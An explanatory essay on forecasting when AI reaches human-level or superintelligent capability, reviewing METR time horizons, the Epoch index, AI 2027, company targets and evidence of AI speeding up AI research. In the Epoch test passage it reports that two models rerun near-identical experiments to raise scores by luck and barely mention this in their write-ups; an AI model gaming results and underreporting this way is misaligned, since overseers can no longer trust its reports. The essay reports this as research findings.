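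Errors in the current horizon have little effect on the forecast dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift the dates by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Requiring more reliable work shifts the dates somewhat more. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, the dates in the table are about 7 to 16 months too early for a model that succeeds four times in five, depending on the doubling time.

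Another weakness of the curve is that a tenfold increase doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models crossed this easier range after 2022, which may explain part of the fast growth since 2023. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which is reassuring for extrapolation within the range of lengths the tasks cover.

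Even short-range forecasts from the trend have missed by a good deal. Greenblatt had found the case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 reasonably compelling, but GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that was too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours. Slightly under two doublings a year would have given a little less than 20, and she went higher because growth had recently looked faster. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Both misses amount to less than a year of progress, which is much smaller than most errors in the history of AI forecasting.

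The main difficulty is that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a researcher, or whether any horizon on tasks of this kind would be enough. Chess programmers had a similar curve, but they knew the threshold, which was the world champion's rating. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs depend on colleagues, background knowledge and goals that are hard to state. METR compares a model's performance to that of a new hire or a freelancer with little context.

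METR tried to reduce this problem in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) puts the doubling time at four months. It reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially and that the models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't refute the trend, but judgement could be improving at the same rate from a lower level or much more slowly. A few more rounds of the same tests should help to show which.

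### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it can still compare models after they reach the top score on any single one. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high ability estimate, even if it was never tested on easy ones.

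The best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, the group's newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, ahead of the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, so at the old rate the gain was worth a little over four months:

5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 0.36 years

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score about a week later. Two models from different companies are better evidence of faster progress than one, but two data points at the end of a curve can't show how long the faster pace will last.

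The index has no score that corresponds to AGI. It can show that progress has sped up, but a forecaster who wants a date from it must convert its scores into another measure, such as a time horizon, and then choose a threshold. The doubts about both measures also apply to the converted figures.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast built on these curves is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over the coding in AI research in early 2027, then the research itself, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his colleagues expected it later, though readers often treated 2027 as the group's central estimate.

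The supporting model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The forecasters used two methods. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon to a guessed threshold. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of machine learning tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and a real job, such as working in a huge code base or without frequent feedback. The second method is close to a roadmap in form, but the durations came from the forecasters' judgement, and the gaps were abilities rather than pieces of work that somebody could start on.

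The time-horizon method gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Such a curve has a peculiar property. If the first doubling takes 131 days, all the later ones, however many, fit into a fixed period:

131 + 118 + 106 + … = 131 ÷ 0.1 = 1,310 days

The horizon becomes infinite after about 3.6 years. It reaches one working year in 1.9 years instead of 2.5, and ten working years in 2.4 instead of 3.7.

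The physicist and blogger titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). On such a curve, the starting point hardly matters: the horizon would reach infinity on the same day whether it started at a few nanoseconds or an hour, provided the first doubling took equally long. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly and that the forecasters had given little reason for the 10%.

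Eli Lifland, who led the forecast, accepted several of the technical criticisms and revised the model. He defended the curve's general shape on the grounds that people can keep working on a problem for as long as it takes. An AI that could do the same would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI gets that far. This is a good argument, but it gives no reason to think that the bend has started or that 10% is the right figure, and the date depends on both.

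Early progress was slower than the scenario predicted. tdo's page records a comment that the accelerating curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and no model released that year came close. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the actual top score was about 75%. The AI Futures Project later estimated that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace during 2025.

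In December 2025 the group published a new model. Its inputs include the growth of computing power and of the research workforce, the share of coding that AI can do, and AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing experiments). The model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mainly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. By April 2026, fast progress had led them to revise these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a simpler version with deliberately cautious assumptions (mentioned in a METR progress report, 2026). It predicted near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

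By November, some readers thought the timeline in the *AI 2027* scenario had been too slow. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of that timeline. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors.

The group deserves credit for publishing numbers that others could check and revising them in public. But within twelve months, its medians moved later by years and then earlier again by more than a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the group considers METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, so any error about what that benchmark measures directly affects the group's dates.

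### Targets and lists

OpenAI has set the most specific company targets. In October 2025 it said it wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might completely fail to meet these targets. In September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first one. Outsiders had no agreed test to check this, since OpenAI had set the target and judged the result itself.

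*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

A success rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of about three hours on this work, far below the 16 hours or more on METR's tasks. Growth is easier to reconcile with METR's trend. If success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5, going from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the horizon doubled in a little under four months. The tasks that staff chose to hand over may also have changed, which makes the comparison rough. Extending the same pace to OpenAI's deadline gives:

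17 months ÷ 4 months ≈ 4.25 doublings

3 hours × 2^4.25 ≈ 57 hours

An agent that succeeds half the time on a week and a half of work would be very useful, but a research project often takes months. At this pace, the horizon would reach three working months, about 500 hours, in the spring of 2029. OpenAI's target therefore depends on progress speeding up, or on an automated researcher not needing to handle a whole project as a single task.

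Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such company figures to attack the public forecasts. He calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* curve, the factors were 111 and 114. Growth at METR's recent pace would close a 33-fold gap, about five doublings, in less than two years. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that slower growth continues, the forecast dates move back by much more than two years. However, four months is a short period, and the 50% figures from March to October don't show the same slowdown.

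OpenAI's target sets a goal and a date, but doesn't specify what researchers must do to get there. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, comes closer by listing what is missing. It defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. The abilities include mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

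GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, the ability to keep learning from experience. Their overall scores rose from 27% to 57% in the 29 months between releases, and a straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2029, but that line doesn't show when the memory score will start to rise. Hendrycks and colleagues list what a machine must do, as DiVincenzo's criteria do for quantum computers. Unlike the quantum panel, they don't assess which methods might achieve it.

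Epoch AI has published the nearest thing to a list of remaining work. It divides the research at a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Its researchers suggest tracking the share of tasks automated and extending that trend. They describe the list as a first attempt and ask readers to report omissions. Like the 1976 fusion plan, the list breaks the work into parts, but it doesn't give their durations or order, or explain what would move a task from 2 to 5. That may be because training a better model is a large part of what every task needs. A single advance in training could raise dozens of the ratings at once, so although the list is a good way to measure progress, adding up a time for each task would be a poor way to estimate the years remaining.

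### AI that speeds up AI research

People drove most of the progress in all the trends. If AI now does a large part of the work, projections based on past rates may be too slow.

METR investigated the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, because Anthropic thought it could help competitors. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.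 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. At 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the published points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Such a jump might not recur. METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump, but readers can't check its strongest reasons.

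Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Models improve because companies use more computing power in training and because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply the whole acceleration. Suppose that methods had provided between half and two thirds of earlier progress:

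½ + ½ × 3 = 2

⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2

Methods must then be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which Cotra widened to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Finding a better method also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. She assumed that these matter equally, so that output depends on the square root of each. To get two to three times the output with the same computing power, the company needs the square of that in work:

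2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times as much work

She raised this to about 10 because the easy discoveries are made first, and sustaining a faster pace takes more and more work. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated that AI was making them about 12 times as fast. The two numbers are close, but neither is a measurement, and people's estimates of their own productivity are often wrong.

Cotra wrote that a simple extrapolation of this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, and that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. The extrapolation depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If experiments limit progress more than this assumption implies, faster thinking will soon stop helping, as in the invented nanotechnology example. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about AI speeding up AI research rests on shakier data and assumptions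 than most people realise, and that companies should run experiments to measure how much extra research effort helps when computing power is fixed.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the narrower question of whether AI can come up with a good new method by itself (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and two models that had never seen the paper about it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

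After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to raise their scores by luck, and barely mentioned this in their write-ups. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method during training but still didn't fully match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

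This result is compatible with METR's. AI could double a company's pace of research by writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and still need people to decide what to try. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), where agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, most other tests cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

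Epoch AI tested only a few models on one invention, and the two models that had not seen the answer were out of date by November. Owen and Bye stress that scores are rising fast. The test is a good milestone because it has a clear pass mark and researchers can repeat it with each new human invention. If a model passed several times, that would be strong evidence that the automated researcher was close.

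### Does it still need a new idea?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the present approach can lead to advanced AI. Some researchers think that large language models lack something basic, such as the ability to learn continually from experience or to plan with a model of the physical world, and that nobody yet knows how to supply it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known of them. Even so, MIRI quotes him as saying in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer.

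Others reply that AI progress has always needed new ideas and that the trends already include their effects. Researchers learned around 2024 to make models reason at length before answering, and the time horizon kept growing at least as fast as before. On this view, forecasters can expect more new ideas without knowing what they will be. Chipmakers kept half-pitch on its trend through ideas that were not known in advance, but they did not keep clock speeds on trend.

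The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The trend has continued for years and has recently sped up, and the field spends far more on looking for ideas than it did a decade ago. But the trend is strongest on tasks that a computer can score, because companies can train models on these automatically by trial and error. Most of the abilities that sceptics consider missing can't be scored this way, and METR's few tests of them gave poor results. Even if a trend in one kind of ability reflects every idea that improved it, it can be weak evidence about another kind.

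A forecaster can allow for missing ideas without knowing what they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky's guess, which MIRI reports, is that superintelligence needs zero to two more innovations as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. As an invented example, give zero, one and two equal chances, and suppose that such innovations arrive at random, one every five years on average:

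| Innovations needed | Chance they arrive within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 63% | 98% |
| Two | 26% | 91% |
| Average | 63% | 96% |

The average probability is above one half after five years, but anyone who knew that two innovations were needed would think five years unlikely to be enough. The table leaves out the time needed to put each innovation to use, and the rate of one every five years is a guess. AI may also help find the next innovation, which would shorten the wait.

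### Feasibility, timing and MIRI's conclusion

MIRI's expectations are much like those in the bottom row. It would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away. It says these numbers don't come from a formal method. It bases them on the recent pace of progress and on the money and talent now devoted to finding ways forward. It gives little weight to company leaders' predictions because companies benefit from hype.

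MIRI argues that scientists have been much better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when a breakthrough will make it possible. Its examples are Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and the recurring prediction that fusion is twenty years away. Both are weaker evidence than they seem, but the study by Fye and colleagues supports the general claim. People can also disagree about feasibility, as they do with nanotechnology, but the question is simpler for human-level AI because human brains already exist.

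MIRI doesn't expect the timing to become clearer as AI improves. Twenty years ago, researchers could name things that AI couldn't do, such as recognising images, translating well or playing Go. AI can now do all of these, and MIRI describes what AI still lacks as mostly intangible. Progress may also come in sudden steps, especially if AI starts to improve itself. MIRI concludes that if governments want to prevent superintelligence, they will have to act before anyone knows how much time remains.

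This conclusion requires a chance of early arrival that is too large to ignore, but not a short timeline. It also requires the belief that superintelligence would be disastrous if it came before people knew how to control it. Someone who rejects that belief can agree with everything MIRI says about timing and still oppose its policy. Acting early also has a downside, because a ban that came thirty years too soon would give up thirty years of benefits.

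A government could instead wait for agreed warning signs, and companies have already defined some. Anthropic's safety policy sets an acceleration threshold, met when AI roughly doubles the earlier pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that its models had not reached the policy's early warning level for automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that level. METR published the review in November, after eleven weeks inside the company. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the acceleration threshold, because of what it expected from future models.
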